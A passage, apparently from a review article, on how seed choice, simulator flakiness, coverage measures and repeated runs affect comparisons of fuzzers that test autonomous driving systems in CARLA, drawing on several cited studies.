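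These reversals are much weaker evidence of a seed effect. If violations occurred independently and at a steady rate, two runs with an expected count of 50 would differ by about eight on average, even with identical seeds. Eighteen of the 25 differences between a map's first and second sets are smaller than that. Yang and colleagues conclude that starting scenarios have a "substantial influence", which seems right for the choice of map. But for similar sets on one map, their experiment can't separate the effect of the seeds from ordinary variation between runs.

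The exception is SAMOTA, which found 10 violations on one Town05 set with LMDrive and 50 on the other. If violations were independent random events, chance would hardly ever produce such a gap. Yang and colleagues point out that SAMOTA's search depends heavily on where it starts, which may explain the gap. But they also report that CARLA can become unstable in long experiments, and a single run can't rule out a technical problem.

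Other results barely depended on the seeds. With InterFuser in Town01, the five fuzzers ranked in the same order on both seed sets. ScenarioFuzz found more violations than SAMOTA in all ten rows, and more than DriveFuzz in nine.

With shared seeds, ScenarioFuzz's average lead over DriveFuzz was 16% on InterFuser, 14% on LMDrive and 57% on Autoware. In its developers' experiment, where it used its own corpus, it found 103% more failing scenarios. The two experiments used different systems and counted failures differently, but the smaller lead with shared seeds is consistent with the corpus having produced much of the original gain.

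Sharing seeds also has a drawback, because in this experiment it meant removing ScenarioFuzz's map-based corpus, which is part of the tool. The results are useful for comparing search methods, but a tester choosing a complete tool should also compare the fuzzers running on their own seeds.

The same method also produced all four seed sets. Two sets generated randomly by that method probably differ much less than, for example, a set of recorded intersections and a set of empty roads. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method of building seeds is best.

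### Map coverage

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the map the ego vehicle covered. They placed a waypoint every five metres along the roads and calculated the share that the ego vehicle passed. The table shows this share, averaged over the two sets, with the average number of unique violations in brackets.

| System and map | AV-Fuzzer | DriveFuzz | SAMOTA | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz |
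|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, Town01 | 69% (34) | 73% (63) | 13% (27) | 97% (54) | 95% (81) |
| InterFuser, Town05 | 21% (63) | 20% (63) | 3% (26.5) | 47% (116) | 36% (65.5) |
| LMDrive, Town01 | 27% (52) | 66% (52.5) | 21% (39) | 45% (46) | 63% (61) |
| LMDrive, Town05 | 20% (46.5) | 15% (57.5) | 20% (30) | 24% (62) | 29% (64.5) |
| Autoware, Town01 | 51% (20.5) | 91% (23) | 70% (17.5) | 92% (33) | 97% (36) |

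Fuzzers that covered more of the map tended to find more violations, but not consistently. The fuzzer with the highest coverage found the most violations in three of the five rows. With LMDrive in Town01, DriveFuzz covered more than twice as much of the map as AV-Fuzzer but found almost the same number of violations.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a car that drives on more roads encounters more unusual situations. Their rule for duplicates may also contribute, since they count the same fault again whenever it appears more than 30 metres from an earlier occurrence.

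The coverage figures also suggest that the fuzzers did not use the shared seeds to the same extent. The planned routes in each Town05 set covered 46% to 49% of the map, but SAMOTA's drives with InterFuser covered only 3%. Some drives may have ended early, and SAMOTA may also have spent most of its ten hours on a few of the 100 seeds. At DriveFuzz's original average of 150 seconds per run, running all 100 seeds once would take more than four hours.

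### Code coverage

The fuzzers reached almost the same code coverage, from 32.40% to 32.45% on InterFuser and from 40.07% to 40.12% on LMDrive. An end-to-end system passes its sensor data through the same few functions in every frame, and its driving decisions depend on the numbers inside a neural network, which code coverage doesn't measure.

In one InterFuser function, DriveFuzz executed a line that AV-Fuzzer missed. The line handles an empty compass reading, which comes from a known bug in CARLA and doesn't change how the car drives.

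Code coverage on Autoware differed by less than one percentage point across the five fuzzers, even though Autoware has separate modules with much more conventional code. TM-Fuzzer reached 14.30%, ScenarioFuzz 13.70%, and the other three 13.35%. TM-Fuzzer's advantage came mainly from code that monitors processes and graphics cards. Coverage of the perception and control code was identical for all five fuzzers, and coverage of the planning code differed by only 0.04 percentage points.

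This fits DriveFuzz's test of Autoware, in which Kim and colleagues saw code coverage level off near 32% while new misbehaviour kept appearing. The 32% and the 13–14% aren't directly comparable, because coverage depends on the software version and on which files the researchers include. In both cases, though, code coverage would have been a poor guide to when to stop or which seeds to keep.

The causes of DriveFuzz's bugs help explain why. Of the 30 new bugs in the two driving systems, six were missing features and two were badly chosen settings. A test cannot execute code for a missing feature, and a badly chosen setting can cause failures in code that runs on every drive. Most of the other bugs were logic errors, some of which appear only when routinely executed code receives unusual values. For example, Behavior Agent's obstacle check runs normally on a straight road and fails only when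 the other car is in a different lane.

Yang and colleagues note that none of the five fuzzers uses code coverage to choose scenarios. A fuzzer that did might reach more of Autoware's planning code, but these experiments don't show that it would find more bugs.

### Seeds in ordinary software fuzzing

Researchers who fuzz ordinary programs encountered this problem earlier. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation, and many of the papers didn't describe their seeds properly. In its own experiments, a fuzzer's results could change greatly with the seed, and an empty seed file sometimes worked surprisingly well. It recommended testing several kinds of seed and describing them in detail.

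Herrera and colleagues followed in 2021 with *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, whose experiments took more than 33 years of processor time. They compared six ways of choosing seeds, including an empty file, a single file and a collection of thousands. The best results came from reduced collections, which keep just enough files to run the same parts of the program as the full collection. They also advised researchers never to evaluate a fuzzer with only one seed. Kim and colleagues used only one when they tested DriveFuzz's feedback.

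The reduction method, which keeps only seeds with new code coverage, doesn't transfer easily to driving. If almost every seed runs the same code, it would discard nearly the whole corpus. A driving tester would need another measure, such as road type or the ego vehicle's behaviour.

### A head start from an earlier search

Sometimes the seeds already contain the results of a search. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Helali Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes Deeper, a tool that generates winding roads to make a lane-keeping system leave its lane. The paper reports that random starting roads didn't work well within a reasonable time when a failure required most of the car to be outside the lane, but it gives no figures.

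They therefore prepared a "quality population seed", a shared pool of starting roads. About 90% came from an improved random generator that also varied the sharpness of bends and the length of road segments. The other 10% came from an earlier five-hour run of Deeper, and included only roads where more than half of the car had left the lane.

With this pool, Deeper's best new search method found at least twice as many failures in five hours as the best tool in a 2021 competition. The competition tools didn't start from Deeper's pool, so the comparison has the confound described above. The five hours also exclude the five-hour run that produced part of the pool. Including that run doubles the simulation time for a single test, but it adds little per test if a team reuses the pool many times.

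Comparisons within Deeper are fairer because all its search methods used the same seed pool. In ten two-hour runs with a speed limit, every run of the new genetic algorithm found more failures than any run of the older method, NSGA-II, so good seeds did not make up for a search method poorly suited to the task.

### Seeds that mislead the search

Seeds can also make a search worse. *Search-based Crash Reproduction using Behavioral Model Seeding* (Derakhshanfar, Devroey and colleagues, 2019) studied a tool that tries to recreate reported crashes in Java programs. It compared searches with and without material from the programs' existing tests, and repeated each search 30 times.

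Depending on the settings, the existing tests made the tool significantly more successful on one or two crashes and significantly less successful on four or five. Seeding helped with one crash because it needed text in a special format, which an existing test contained. Another crash needed only an empty string and a missing object. When every starting test was a copy of an existing one, the search began with more elaborate uses of the program and took longer to find this simple case.

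Some of the losses had practical causes. For one crash, the existing tests took more than an hour to run, and for another, a security error stopped the tool from using them. Seeds for driving systems may likewise be slow to simulate or fail to load.

A second method, which learned from the source code and the tests which sequences of operations were possible and then generated new combinations, did better. It significantly improved the results for three or four crashes and worsened them for at most one. The researchers think that seeds help when they are close to the crash and varied enough, but can misdirect the search when they show the program being used in a different way. A driving corpus of only complicated junctions might similarly delay finding a fault that appears on an empty road.

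### When the same scenario gives different results

Two runs with identical seeds may still differ because the simulator is inconsistent. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with an end-to-end system whose randomness was controlled. Of these scenarios, 40 (31%) were flaky, meaning that the number or type of violations changed between runs.

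In one scenario, the ego vehicle meets a red car at a four-way stop. The ten runs produced four different outcomes:

- The ego vehicle passed safely.
- It collided with the red car.
- The two cars blocked each other and neither moved.
- They blocked each other until the ego vehicle pushed through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

The researchers suspect that tiny differences in position grew into completely different drives. Such differences can arise when a program adds the same decimal numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, or when parts of the simulator run at slightly different times.

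Results varied most in one scenario because CARLA's collision sensor counted anywhere from zero to five collisions, even though a bug made the ego vehicle drive through a solid barrier every time.

Collisions with other vehicles varied most, which is unfortunate because every fuzzer looks for them. Collisions with pedestrians didn't vary at all.

The same researchers ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and found no differences between repeated runs. MetaDrive didn't reset properly between scenarios at first, so they had to force a full reset before each one. The two tests used different driving systems and traffic, so they don't isolate the effect of the simulator. The CARLA version used, 0.9.10.1, predates CARLA's deterministic physics. Yang and colleagues used CARLA's synchronous mode with fixed time steps but acknowledge that some inconsistency may remain.

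Testers can easily mistake random variation between runs for a seed effect. Suppose two seed sets are equally dangerous, and each contains one scenario that ends in a crash half the time. If a tester runs each set once, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them produces a crash and therefore looks more dangerous.

Fuzzing can magnify the difference, because a chance crash or near miss in the first few runs changes which scenario the fuzzer mutates next. The two searches may soon explore completely different traffic.

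Repeated runs of the same search method can find very different numbers of failures. In *SimFusion*, one baseline ran every scenario of an emergency-braking test in CARLA. Its six three-hour runs found between 32 and 150 failures each. The search itself is random, so the simulator may not have caused most of the variation.

In another test, where a slower car cuts in, SimFusion's new method averaged 177 failures and the baseline 129. But if each of the new method's six runs is compared with each of the baseline's six, the baseline found more failures in 6 of the 36 pairs. Someone who ran each method once would have had a one in six chance of ranking them wrongly.

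### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison starts by giving every fuzzer the same seeds, from several sets and more than one map. It then repeats each combination of fuzzer and seed set, with new random numbers for the fuzzer but the same seeds. The repeats show how much the results vary by chance. Here are two invented examples, with three runs per set:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Likely seed effect? |
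|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer A | 48, 52, 61 | 57, 49, 50 | No |
| Fuzzer B | 48, 52, 50 | 70, 66, 73 | Yes |

If a researcher had only the first run from each set, both fuzzers would appear to do better on set 2.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment to find out how flaky the simulator is. At five minutes per run, this takes about 25 hours. They would also like researchers to run every generated scenario ten times where possible, though few would have time for this in a long fuzzing test.

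Repeating runs takes a lot of simulator time. Testing one driving system with five fuzzers, four seed sets and ten repeats of ten hours takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days on one simulator. A smaller experiment with two fuzzers, two seed sets and ten repeats of five hours takes 200 hours, as much as Yang and colleagues used on InterFuser alone. It would compare fewer tools but give much more reliable results.

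The fuzzers also need equal budgets, and the length of the budget can affect the ranking. On InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz led TM-Fuzzer by 61 violations to 58.5 after five hours, but TM-Fuzzer led by 85 to 73.25 after ten. The budget should also include preparation time. Counting the time spent collecting training data, divided among six runs, raised *SimFusion*'s average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

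Finally, someone has to check the failures and group them by cause. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 violations that TM-Fuzzer found on InterFuser, and judged that the ego vehicle had not caused 13 of them, including 12 of the 34 collisions. They then tried stricter rules that ignored collisions from behind and lane departures shorter than five seconds. In a new run, these rules cut the number of reports from 36 to 16, and only two of the 16 were false alarms.

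Even genuine violations may stem from the same fault. Lane departures made up 689 of the 1,186 unique violations on InterFuser, and 482 of these happened at junctions, typically because the car didn't steer enough in a turn. If most of them share that cause, the rankings largely reflect how often each fuzzer made InterFuser turn. A single fault can also cause different types of violation. One bug that DriveFuzz found caused a collision in some places and a lane departure in others.

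Counting groups of similar failures instead of individual failures can reverse the ranking of fuzzers. In *SimFusion*'s emergency-braking test, a method that predicts results to run fewer simulations found an average of 164 failures, compared with 76 for the CARLA baseline. But when the developers grouped similar failures, the predictive method covered only 11% of the groups, while the baseline covered 60%.

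The drives in each of these groups look alike but may not share a cause. Kim and colleagues traced each failure to a faulty module. That method works for Autoware, but in an end-to-end system such as InterFuser, one network does most of the driving, so researchers may have to settle for groups of similar failures.
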